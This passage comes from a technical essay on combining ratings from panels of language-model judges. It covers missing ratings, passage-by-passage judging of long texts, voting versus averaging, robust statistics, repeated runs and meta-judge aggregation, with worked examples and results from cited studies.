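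Chen and colleagues count a missing rating as an error, which makes sense in a test of judges. In a panel score, doing so would penalise the report for the judge's failure. Suppose judges A, B and C would give a report 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, for an average of 0.7. If C fails and the evaluator enters a zero, the average drops to 0.53. If the evaluator leaves C out, the average rises to 0.8, because C is the strictest judge.

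When a judge gives no rating, leaving the rating out is better than entering a zero, but it makes texts rated by different sets of judges hard to compare. Ratings are also missing mainly for the longest texts and for sensitive topics, so they are not missing at random. The evaluator should first retry with a shorter prompt, and then report how many judges rated each text.

### Panels of strong and weak judges

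Li, Wu and colleagues compared panels of strong and weak judges in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (NewSum workshop, 2025). They describe their subject as long-form text, but the texts are the short news summaries of SummEval, some only one or two sentences long. The study is therefore evidence about panels, but not about the effect of text length.

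The task was to find the poor summaries, those that developers of summarization systems had rated 1, 2 or 3 out of 5. Poor summaries were rare in most dimensions (7% for fluency, for example), so Li, Wu and colleagues calculated F1 for them separately. The strong panel averaged the scores of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and the weak panel those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Prometheus 2 and Mixtral 8x7B:

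| Dimension | Best strong judge | Strong panel | Best weak judge | Weak panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Fluency | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Relevance | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

In this test, the choice of judges mattered far more than combining them. The strong panel beat its best member by two or three points in every dimension. The weak panel gained almost nothing over its best member and did worse on coherence. It also did worse than the best strong judge alone, whereas Verga and colleagues had found that several cheaper models combined could judge short factual answers better than GPT-4.

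Li, Wu and colleagues also tried every combination of their eight judges. The median macro F1 for coherence rose from 0.61 for one judge to 0.65 for three and 0.68 for seven. Part of this increase is automatic, because any panel of seven must include at least two of the three strong judges. The best panel of three scored 0.78 and the best panel of seven 0.77. These two scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same human ratings to pick the best panels and to score them.

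The strong panel worked partly because its members had different biases about length. Llama 3 70B tended to rate longer summaries as irrelevant, and GPT-4 penalised very short ones for leaving out details. It is unknown whether judges also differ in this way on texts of 9,000 tokens.

### Reading the whole text at once

The simplest way to judge a long text is to give the judge all of it. In the research-report test by Huang and colleagues, the judge receives the research question, the whole report and several criteria. It scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1 and gives a brief reason.

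Judges can miss errors when they evaluate a long text all at once. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, had Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mark the errors in translations. They presented the same material in pieces averaging 103, 507 or 2,713 tokens, counting both the original and the translation. The judges found far fewer errors when the pieces were longer, and for Haiku and GPT-4o, the ranking of the translation systems also became less accurate.

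The length of the judges' answers may be part of the reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 300 tokens when it marked errors in a whole document at once, but about 1,000 in total when it marked the same document in segments. Almost all ordinary chatbot answers are shorter than 516 tokens, so a complete list of errors would be unusually long for a chatbot answer. Giving the judges examples of similar length hardly helped.

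An error's position also affects whether judges find it. According to *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), models checking financial documents find errors most easily in the last third and least easily in the middle third. Huang, He and colleagues also found that the accuracy of language model judges depended strongly on the error's position and the text's length. In the stories studied by Li, Guo and colleagues, contradictions tended to appear around the middle, which may be where judges are most likely to miss them. Adding judges helps little if they all miss errors in the same part of the text.

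### Reading one passage at a time

Domhan and Zhu largely solved the problem by showing the judge the full document but asking it to mark errors in only one sentence at a time. The number of errors found then stayed much more stable across lengths, the ranking of the systems remained reliable, and the marked errors matched those of human annotators more closely. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) uses the same method for literary translations.

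These results may not carry over fully to reports. The longest pieces in the test were five unrelated documents joined together, and most translation errors are visible in a single sentence. Domhan and Zhu did not test consistency errors across a document, and they note that the method cannot penalise a missing sentence.

Asking a judge about each sentence separately is also expensive, because every call includes the whole document. A report of 9,000 tokens has roughly 300 sentences, so one judge would process 2.7 million input tokens. Caching the document reduces the price. Asking about ten sections instead takes 90,000 tokens.

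For very long texts, an evaluator can show the judge one chapter at a time. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, compared four ways of scoring novels averaging 121,000 tokens, with the average reader rating on Goodreads as the human reference. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation. When there are no ties, this is the share of pairs of novels that both sets of scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

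| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole book at once | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Score each chapter, then average | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Update one score after each chapter | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Summarise the book, then score the summary | 0.13 | 0.14 |

All of these correlations are weak. A value of 0.15 means the judge puts about 58% of pairs in the right order. With 150 test books, the standard error is roughly 0.055, so the difference between averaging chapters and using a summary could easily be due to chance. Reading the whole book at once did worst, but Yang and Jin could test it only on books that fit in the context window.

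Several judges can reuse one summary, but if it leaves out a flaw, they all miss that flaw. A summary also loses much of the original prose, even though Yang and Jin added excerpts to theirs. GPT-4o's correlation for writing quality was 0.10 when it was given chapters and 0.05 when it was given summaries.

A judge that sees only one passage may lack the information it needs, so Yang and Jin gave theirs a summary of the earlier chapters. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that additional documents help judges most when an answer's errors can't be seen in the answer alone. The same probably applies to a section that relies on a definition given earlier in the report.

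### From ten sections to one answer

Answers about passages still have to become an answer about the text. Suppose three judges answer the question "Does this section give a source for its main claim?" for each of a report's ten sections:

| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
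| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Does every section give a source?" requires ten yes answers, so the result is "no" for A and B and "yes" for C. "Do most sections give a source?" requires six, so the result is "yes" for all three. The share of yes answers is 0.9 for A and B and 1 for C, which keeps information that both yes/no results lose. A question such as "Does the report state its limitations anywhere?" requires only one yes answer.

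When the question is whether every section passes, the order of the steps also matters. If each judge first reaches a verdict on the whole report, the panel votes two to one for "no". If the panel first votes on each section, all ten sections pass and the answer is "yes".

The difference can be large. If all ten sections give a source and each judge wrongly answers "no" 5% of the time, independently across sections and judges, one judge passes the report with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A majority vote on the three judges' overall verdicts raises this only to 65%, while voting on each section first raises it to 93%. If the criterion were that "most" sections give a source, even a single judge would almost never fail the report.

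When the judges vote on each section first, a lone "no" counts as a mistake. If A and B had each spotted a real gap that the others missed, the vote would hide both gaps. For a critical question, the evaluator should therefore check the sections where the judges disagree.

### Collecting evidence before answering

A judge can also search the text for evidence before answering. In the evaluation of research reports described in *Thomson* (2026), a judge considers each yes/no question separately, reasons step by step and quotes the passages that address or contradict the point. An evaluator can check automatically whether a quotation occurs in the report. A "no" is harder to check when it means that something is missing, because there is no passage to quote.

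There is some evidence that asking judges for explanations helps. When Domhan and Zhu asked for a brief explanation of each translation error, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o ranked the translation systems more accurately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well with or without explanations. The effect of length remained for all three models.

Collecting evidence is especially useful for finding contradictions between distant passages. The checker used by Li, Guo and colleagues first extracts passages that could conflict, such as statements about time or a character's abilities. It then compares them in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For each contradiction, it records the quotations, their positions and why they conflict.

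Comparing every passage with every other soon becomes impractical, because n passages form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten sections form 45 pairs, and 60 paragraphs form 1,770. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) measures repetition by comparing pairs of paragraphs, and for this reason uses at most 30 pairs per report. In a report of 60 paragraphs, that would cover fewer than 2% of the pairs. Extracting the relevant passages first reduces the number of comparisons, but the judge will miss a contradiction unless it extracts both conflicting passages. Several judges could help by pooling the passages they extract before comparing them.

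## Averaging and voting

In the worked example, judges A, B and C each answered yes to three of the five questions about a report's coherence, but not to the same three. The panel score is 0.6, 0.8 or 0.2, depending on how the evaluator combines the 15 answers.

With k judges, the share of them that answer yes to question q about item i is

p(i,q) = (1/k) Σ y(i,j,q), summed over the k judges.

For the five questions, the shares are 1, 2/3, 2/3, 0 and 2/3. Three simple rules turn them into a panel score:

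| Rule | Panel score | Value of each question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/Q) Σ p(i,q) | 1, 0.67, 0.67, 0, 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Majority | Share of questions with p(i,q) > 1/2 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.8 |
| Unanimity | Share of questions with p(i,q) = 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 |

The rules differ only on questions 2, 3 and 5, where one judge disagrees with the other two. The majority rule rounds 2/3 up to 1, and the unanimity rule rounds it down to 0.

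The majority score of 0.8 is higher than any single judge's score. If the pass mark were 0.7, each judge alone would fail the report, but the panel would pass it. This happens because each judge answers no to a different question and the other two outvote it. If all three judges had answered no to the same two questions, every rule would give 0.6.

### Which errors each rule keeps small

When one number has to represent several ratings, the mean minimises the sum of squared differences from the ratings, the median minimises the sum of absolute differences, and the most common rating minimises the number of mismatches. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) applies this principle to scores sampled from a single model. *TRACT* (2025) points out that a model implicitly minimises mismatches when it outputs its most likely answer, as it normally does. That makes sense for labels, but on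 a scale from 1 to 5, it counts a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong when the correct rating is 5.

The mean is a good choice when the evaluator wants a score for ranking reports or tracking small improvements. A majority vote suits an evaluator who needs a verdict on each question, for example to tell the writer what to fix, provided that a wrong "yes" is as harmful as a wrong "no".

If a wrong "yes" is c times as bad as a wrong "no", the panel should answer yes only when the probability that "yes" is correct exceeds c/(1 + c). With c = 1 the threshold is 1/2, which gives the majority rule. With c = 2 it is 2/3, so a panel of three must be unanimous to answer yes, because two votes out of three do not exceed the threshold.

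This reasoning treats the share of yes votes as a probability, but that share is too high if the judges say yes too easily. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) studies such judges and finds that a majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the outputs that should have failed. A "minority veto", which fails an output after a small fixed number of rejections, rejected 30.9% of them and still accepted 95.5% of the good outputs. The veto still let through more than two thirds of the bad outputs because it only works if some judges notice the problem.

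### Ties, missing answers and outliers

Using an odd number of judges prevents ties on yes/no questions. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges check answers against yes/no assertions. Claude Opus 4.6 marked 63.5% of the assertions as passed, GPT-5.4 Thinking 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%. Any two of these judges would have tied on at least 11.1% of the assertions.

That lowest figure is for Claude and GPT-5.4, and almost all of their disagreements go in the same direction. Their pass rates differ by 9.9 points, so Claude must have passed and GPT-5.4 failed about 10.5% of the assertions, with the reverse on only about 0.6%. A third judge is still useful for breaking ties, but if the three judges differ only in severity, the majority verdict is always the middle judge's, and the panel adds nothing to it.

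On a graded scale, three judges can each give a different rating, such as 0, 1 and 3, which leaves no majority. *JudgeBlender* (Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) used three small open models to rate the relevance of short search passages from 0 to 3, and compared four ways of breaking such ties: picking one of the tied ratings at random, taking the highest, taking the lowest, or averaging them. It also tested plain averaging without a vote. Across all five rules, Cohen's kappa with human labels was between 0.25 and 0.26, and Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.46 and 0.48. Voting with random tie-breaking had the highest kappa and plain averaging had the highest alpha. This fits the principle above if the paper's version of alpha gives credit for near misses, but the differences are too small to matter much.

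Missing answers have a larger effect, and not only on the average. If judge C's response to the worked example is unreadable, the scores are:

| Treatment of judge C | Mean | Majority | Median of the judges' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| C answers normally | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Software records five zeros | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Evaluator leaves C out, tie counts as no | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Evaluator leaves C out, tie counts as half | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

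With C left out, the majority score depends on how the two tied questions are handled. Missing answers also affect rules that require a fixed number of votes. A missing answer acts as a rejection if an output needs a certain number of "valid" votes to pass, but helps the output pass if it takes a certain number of "invalid" votes to fail it. *Beyond Consensus* favours the rule that counts "invalid" votes, partly because its data contain few invalid outputs that could wrongly pass. That reason would not apply to an evaluator whose texts are often bad.

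Some evaluations record failures as zeros. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) found in *RoPoLL* that, averaged over 13 open models, the judges' output was unreadable for 0.6% of chatbot answers in one collection and 3.4% in another. For the smallest judge, the rate reached 33% on multilingual prompts. If the correct score is 7 and one judge in a panel of three returns a zero a third of the time, the panel's mean is too low by an average of 7 × (1/3) × (1/3), or about 0.8 points.

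The median and the trimmed mean are less sensitive to such outliers. For a trimmed mean, the evaluator sorts the ratings, drops the g lowest and the g highest, and averages the rest:

T = (x(g+1) + … + x(k−g)) / (k − 2g)

If one of five judges fails and the ratings are 0, 6, 7, 7 and 8, the mean is 5.6 and the median is 7. The trimmed mean, which drops the g lowest and g highest ratings, is 6.7 with g = 1. If a second judge fails and the ratings are 0, 0, 7, 7 and 8, the median is still 7, but the trimmed mean drops to 4.7. To choose a large enough g, the evaluator would have had to know how many judges would fail. With three judges and g = 1, the trimmed mean is the median.

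Acharya and colleagues recommend the geometric median for judges that rate several dimensions at once. The geometric median is the set of scores with the smallest total distance from the judges' sets of scores. On a scale from 0 to 5, a judge might give 0 for accuracy and 5 for style when the others give about 2.5 for both. Each score is possible, but the combination is far from the others', so it has little influence on the result. When the researchers replaced some of the scores with random extremes of this kind, the geometric median beat the mean by about 19%.

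These errors were artificial. In tests with ordinary imprecision, the mean did best, as theory predicts for errors centred on the correct score. With three judges and normally distributed errors, the variance of the median is about 35% higher than that of the mean. Repeating a failed call also removes the main reason for using a robust rule, and an outlying score is sometimes correct, as a lone "no" vote can be.

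### What averaging removes

Write each judge's rating of a text as

x(j) = t + b + e(j),

where t is the correct score, b is a bias that all the judges share, and e(j) is judge j's own error, with mean zero and variance s². If these errors are independent, the variance of their sum is ks². Dividing the sum by k divides the variance by k², so the variance of the mean is

ks²/k² = s²/k.

Every rating has the same bias b, so their mean also has bias b. The panel's expected squared error is b² + s²/k.

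Suppose the correct score is 6, every judge tends to rate 1 point too high, and each judge's scores have a standard deviation s of 1.2. The mean of three judges has a standard deviation of 0.69 and the mean of nine has one of 0.4, but both are centred on 7. The typical error (the root of the expected squared error) falls from 1.56 with one judge to 1.22 with three and 1.08 with nine, and cannot fall below 1. When the judges' errors are correlated, the variance of the mean of k judges falls more slowly than s²/k.

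For yes/no questions, voting can make a shared error worse. If three judges are each independently right with probability 0.8, their majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 0.90. With nine judges, it is 0.98. But if a misleading question lowers each judge's probability of being right to 0.4, the majority of three is right with probability 0.35, and the majority of nine with probability 0.27. The average share of correct answers stays at 0.4 in both cases.

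### Probabilities instead of hard answers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A judge that outputs "yes" may have given it a probability of 0.98 or 0.55, and recording both as 1 loses the difference. The evaluator can instead replace y(i,j,q) with the probability of "yes" and average as before. For a graded scale, the evaluator can use the mean of the judge's distribution, Σ s P(s), summed over the possible scores s. For example, a judge might give one text a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another text a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both texts, but the means are 7.4 and 6.6.

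Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean of a judge's output distribution with its most likely answer. They tested GPT-4o and three small open models on pairs of chatbot answers. The mean agreed with the known preferences more often in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

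Nearly all of this gain comes from ties. GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of the pairs, and a tie counted as half right. In those pairs, the better answer had the higher mean score 72% of the time. This adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5), or 3.7 of the 4 points. A panel that averages the answers to 20 or more yes/no questions already has few ties, so it would probably gain less.

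Reasoning before the verdict also makes the probabilities less informative, because a judge that has written an argument for a score then puts nearly all the probability on that score. For GPT-4o on the same task, the standard deviation of the distribution (with scores rescaled from 0 to 1) was 0.10 without reasoning and 0.04 with it. The mean was also more accurate without reasoning in most of the tests that used scores. However, all four judges are old and the answers were short, so skipping reasoning could work much less well for long reports.

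If the evaluator needs a single verdict, combining the probabilities before choosing one works better than combining separate verdicts. Wang and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B each pair of answers in both orders, to counter its position bias, and let it choose the first answer, the second or a tie. Picking a verdict for each order and then combining the two gave an accuracy of 56.7% on RewardBench, while averaging the probabilities first gave 73.1%. For example, suppose the judge gives answer X a probability of 0.9 when X comes first and 0.4 when Y comes first, with the rest going to Y. The two verdicts cancel out, but the average probability for X is (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65, which favours X.

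The same should hold for a panel, although different judges' probabilities may not be comparable. If A gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and B and C give it 0.45 each, the majority vote is no, but the average is 0.62, which favors yes. Whether the average is better depends on whether 0.95 from A means the same as 0.95 from B. Wang and colleagues did not combine different models, so they did not test this.

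### Running one judge several times

An evaluator who can't get the probabilities can estimate them by asking the same judge repeatedly. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 score four answers to each of 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2. The judge was counted as right on a question if the correct answer scored higher than the other three. Accuracy was 71.7% with one run per answer and 81.5% with the mean of eight runs. Three runs were enough for about 70% of that gain.

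Ties explain much of this result too. They fell from 20.4% of questions with one run to 4.5% with eight, and each tie counted as an error. If choosing randomly between the tied answers were right half the time, accuracy would be about 82% with one run and 84% with eight. If it were right a quarter of the time, accuracy would be about 77% and 83%. Lail and Markham describe the gain as noise control rather than new judgement.

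Eight runs raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% even when the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, was set to zero. Repetition still helped because the model's output varied slightly at that setting.

The examples averaged only 576 tokens, so the effect on long texts is unknown, but the cost is easier to predict. Lail and Markham requested all eight responses in one call, so they paid for the input only once. Their eight runs cost five times as much as one, but the ratio is smaller for a long report because most of the cost is input. At their prices for GPT-5.4, a 9,000-token report with a 200-token response costs about 2.6 cents for one run and 4.7 cents for eight. Using three different judges would mean paying for the input three times, so it would cost roughly three times as much as using one.

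The formula for the squared error shows what the extra money buys, once it includes each judge's own bias and the noise from run to run. Let the judges' own biases be independent with mean zero and variance v, and let the noise have variance w. With k judges and m runs of each, the expected squared error is

b² + v/k + w/(km).

More runs reduce only the last term. With b = 0.5 and v = w = 1, nine ratings can produce quite different results:

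| Panel | Shared bias | Judges' own biases | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |
| One judge, nine runs | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 1.36 |
| Three judges, three runs each | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Nine judges, one run each | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.47 |

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), the choice of model was the biggest source of disagreement in ratings of sentiment and toxicity. Bias fell steadily as panels grew from one model to five, with the largest drop when the second model was added. It was lower still when prompts and other settings also varied within a panel.

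Lail and Markham's results also suggest that judges differ even after their noise has averaged out. With eight runs each, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 84.8% and GPT-5.4 reached 81.5%, and Haiku cost about a quarter as much. Trying another judge would have helped more than adding runs of GPT-5.4.

Giving one model several prompts is a compromise between rerunning the same prompt and using several models. When Rahmani and colleagues averaged one model's ratings across three prompts, alpha was 0.49, compared with 0.48 when they averaged the ratings of three models. But the three models also had different prompts, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of using different models.

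### The 2024 panel study

Verga and colleagues built a panel of three judges, called PoLL, from Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. They tested it on six datasets in three settings: questions that require one search for information, questions that require several, and chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena. For the questions, each judge marked a short answer correct or incorrect, and the label with the most votes won. For Chatbot Arena, the judges gave scores from 1 to 5, which the researchers averaged because three judges often produced no clear majority. Acharya and colleagues describe PoLL as always averaging, but it did so only for Chatbot Arena.

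At 2024 prices, the panel cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo cost seven to eight times as much, at $10 and $30.

Accounts of the study also differ on what the panel had to beat. The abstract speaks of a single large judge, meaning GPT-4. Kohli writes that the comparison was with the average individual judge. The published tables show GPT-4 and each of the three members separately, and no average:

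| Judge | Natural Questions (kappa) | TriviaQA (kappa) | HotpotQA (kappa) | Chatbot Arena (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 in all four columns and its own best member in three. The exception was HotpotQA, where Haiku alone did slightly better. On the question datasets, the panel's margins over its best member were small, at most 0.014. Part of GPT-4's deficit came from its prompt. When instructed not to overthink, it matched GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions.

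The best panel member was Haiku on two datasets, Command R on one and GPT-3.5 on one. An evaluator who doesn't know in advance which judge is best for a new kind of text can use a panel to avoid picking a poor one, even if the panel only matches its best member. The results come from short answers and now-obsolete models, so the prices and kappas have little relevance to long reports today.

### Nine judgments per criterion

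*SLR-Eval* (2026) combines different judges with repeated runs. It tests whether AI agents can find flaws in proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes. An agent submits a list of flaws and suggested revisions, often more than 20 of each. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each check the list three times against criteria drawn from the discussion of human experts. A verdict counts as 1 if the agent met the criterion, −1 if the agent contradicted it and 0 otherwise. The score for the criterion is the median of the nine verdicts, so the agent gets credit only if at least five are positive.

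The judges rated 39,698 pairs of a response and a criterion, covering 23 agents and 1,726 criteria. In 85.8% of the pairs, all nine judgments agreed on whether the agent had met the criterion. Fleiss' kappa was 0.84. Replacing the median with the mean barely changed the ranking of the agents (Spearman correlation of 0.997). The score on an individual criterion can still change a lot. For example, three positive verdicts and six zeros give 0 with the median and 0.33 with the mean.

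Two human reviewers independently checked 852 of the pairs:

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a single judgment | 91.3% | 88.5% |
| Agreement with the majority of nine | 92.4% | 89.7% |
| Criteria the reviewer marked as met | 27.7% | 32.3% |
| Mismatches with the majority | 65 | 88 |
| Mismatches where only the reviewer gave credit | 55 | 86 |

The majority vote raised agreement by about the same amount for both reviewers, 1.1 and 1.2 points. The reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6% of the pairs. The panel's level of agreement with each reviewer differed because the reviewers were not equally strict. The panel marked only 22.4% of the criteria as met, closer to Reviewer 1's standard than to Reviewer 2's.

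Reviewer 2 gave credit 9.9 percentage points more often than the panel, so the two had to disagree on at least 9.9% of the pairs, and they disagreed on 10.3%. Voting had therefore removed nearly all the disagreement with Reviewer 2 that it could without making the panel more lenient. The panel matched the two reviewers on 95.8% of the 763 pairs where they agreed, and on the other 32 it withheld credit that both had given.

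## Letting a stronger model give the final rating

A vote gives a judge's "no" the same weight whether the judge quoted two contradictory sentences or misread a table. An evaluator who wants to take the judges' reasons into account can pass them, along with the ratings, to an aggregator model, which some researchers call a meta-judge. In *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) survey the field and find no standard way for a meta-judge to reach its decision.

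### What the aggregator receives and what it does

If the aggregator receives only the verdicts, it has little more information than a simple count provides. For question 3 of the worked example, it would receive one "no" and two "yes" answers. If it also receives the judges' reasons, it can distinguish a specific objection from a vague one, but it cannot check either. If it receives the report too, it can look up the passages the judges quote, but this adds the cost of another model reading the whole report.

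The aggregator can select one judge's rating and adopt it unchanged. It can merge the ratings, for example by combining several lists of errors into one. Or it can decide afresh, using the ratings as advice, and possibly give a rating that no judge gave. A prompt for this last job could look like this:

> Below are a research report, five yes/no questions about its coherence, and three judges' answers with their reasons. For each question, look up every passage that a judge cites, then answer yes or no yourself. Give more weight to a reason that the report confirms than to the number of judges on each side. If you overrule a majority, quote the passage that decided the matter.
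>
> [Full text of the report]
>
> Question 3: Does the report use its key terms in the same sense throughout? Answers received: "No, because section 2 leaves students out of the unemployment figures and section 6 includes them"; "Yes, because the introduction defines the terms"; "Yes, I found no changes of meaning."
>
> [The other four questions, in the same form]

If sections 2 and 6 differ in this way, the aggregator should answer no to question 3, even though two of the three judges answered yes. If it follows the majority on the other questions, the panel score is 0.6, compared with 0.8 for a majority vote. The evaluator also gets a passage to check.

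### Merging error marks: OpeNLGauge

*OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) combines five open-weight judges with a supervisor model. It rates summaries, stories, chatbot replies and other generated texts on one dimension at a time.

Each judge marks the passages that contain errors, explains each error and gives it a severity from 1 to 5. It then rates the text on a five-step scale from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent", and must name at least one error to justify anything below the top rating. The supervisor, Llama 3.3 70B, merges entries in the judges' error lists that describe the same problem in roughly the same place, and cleans up the format. The final score is the plain average of the five ratings, so the supervisor doesn't affect it. The supervisor is also not clearly stronger than the judges, which have 27 to 123 billion parameters.

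The supervisor does not receive a judge's list if that judge's rating is an outlier, meaning at least one point and at least two standard deviations from the mean. With five ratings, this almost never happens. If four judges give the same rating and the fifth differs by d points, the fifth rating is 0.8d from the mean and the standard deviation is 0.4d, so the distance is exactly two standard deviations. Any disagreement among the other four reduces that distance to less than two standard deviations. If the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by four instead of five, the rule never applies. The rule can therefore exclude a list only when four judges give the same rating and the fifth judge's rating differs by two or more points. That judge may be mistaken, or may be the only one to have noticed a serious flaw.

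On QAGS, a collection of 474 short news summaries with human ratings of factual consistency, the average correlations with the human ratings were:

| Judge | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+ 104B | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.630 | 0.571 |
| Mistral Large 2 123B | 0.637 | 0.588 |
| Qwen 2.5 70B | 0.644 | 0.581 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 0.659 | 0.595 |
| Average of the five | 0.689 | 0.579 |
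| GPT-4 alone | 0.637 | 0.532 |

The average beat every member on Spearman's correlation, but three members did better on Kendall's. Ties may explain the difference, because averaged ratings have far fewer of them and the two measures treat ties differently. The average did worse than GPT-4 on chatbot replies.

These results support averaging, but Kartáč and colleagues never had the supervisor produce a score, so they did not test whether its score could outperform the average.

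They also recalculated the correlations for every combination of the five judges. On simplified sentences from Wikipedia, larger panels did better and the full panel did best. On the other datasets, a few smaller panels did better than the full panel, but none did so consistently.

The supervisor's main output is the list of errors. Five experts checked the lists for 40 texts about basketball games. Of the 366 entries, 83% marked a real error and 63% also had a correct explanation. The experts did not check the judges' separate lists, so it's unclear how much the merging helped.

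When Kartáč and colleagues used the system to annotate stories, the judges tended to produce long lists of errors for longer texts, so the prompt limited them to the eight most severe. A similar limit for a research report would keep the supervisor's task manageable, but the supervisor could no longer tell from the number of entries how many errors the report contains.

### Filtering judgments: the 2025 meta-judge framework

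In *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025) use meta-judges to decide which of a judge's verdicts to keep. GPT-4o-mini first chose between two answers, one of them objectively correct, to each of 350 questions from JudgeBench, and was right 61.7% of the time.

Meta-judges then rated each verdict and its explanation from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. Accuracy and logical soundness had a weight of 0.2 each, completeness and relevance 0.15 each, and fairness, clarity and impact 0.1 each. The researchers kept verdicts with a weighted score above 4.5. A verdict could pass with only a 3 for accuracy, since a 5 on every other criterion would bring its score to 4.6.

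The researchers then used the known answers to measure precision, the share of the kept verdicts that were correct:

| Filter | Precision |
|---|---|
| None | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini rating its own verdicts with one overall score | 68.9% |
| Best single meta-judge with the seven criteria (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 70.2% |
| Two meta-judges, discussion | 72.6% |
| Two meta-judges, weighted average | 75.6% |
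| Two meta-judges, majority vote | 77.3% |
| Two meta-judges, discussion, then a summarising model | 65.4% |

The two meta-judges were GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With only two, the "majority vote" kept a verdict only if both scores were above 4.5. Scores of 4.2 and 5 would fail the vote but pass with an average of 4.6. The vote was therefore stricter, and precision doesn't account for the correct verdicts a filter discards. The differences between the rules are also small for a sample of this size. Even if a filter had kept all 350 verdicts, the standard error of a precision near 75% would be 2.3 percentage points.

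The last row matters most for scoring reports. The summarising model worked much like an aggregator that makes a fresh judgement, and it did worse than a vote using the same two meta-judges' scores. Li, Mohamud and colleagues suggest that it had too much to process, because it received the question, both answers, the verdict and all the meta-judges' comments. A long report would make this problem worse.

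In another test, GPT-4o filtered the verdicts of a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, and raised precision from 50.3% to 67.8%. When Llama rated its own verdicts, precision only reached 51.8%. The test didn't include the obvious alternative of having GPT-4o choose between the answers itself.

A filter also differs from a panel because it can discard doubtful verdicts, while an evaluator usually needs a score for every report. The evaluator also rarely has known answers to use in setting the filter's threshold.

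### Judges that discuss

In the discussion in the table above, each meta-judge received the others' scores and explanations and was told to identify points of agreement and analyse differences. Precision was lower than when the two meta-judges worked separately. It fell slightly further with a third meta-judge, and also when the prompts assigned roles such as expert and critic. Li, Mohamud and colleagues think that the opinions converged, leaving less independent information for the final vote to combine. They estimate that discussion also doubles the cost. For three judges and a report of 9,000 tokens, the input would rise from 27,000 to 54,000 tokens.

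Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested a debate format for judging pairs of chatbot answers. One model gave a verdict, then heard from a critic whose prompt encouraged it to disagree, and could then revise its verdict. The researchers repeated each debate after an irrelevant change, such as swapping the order of the two answers, and counted how often the final verdict stayed the same.

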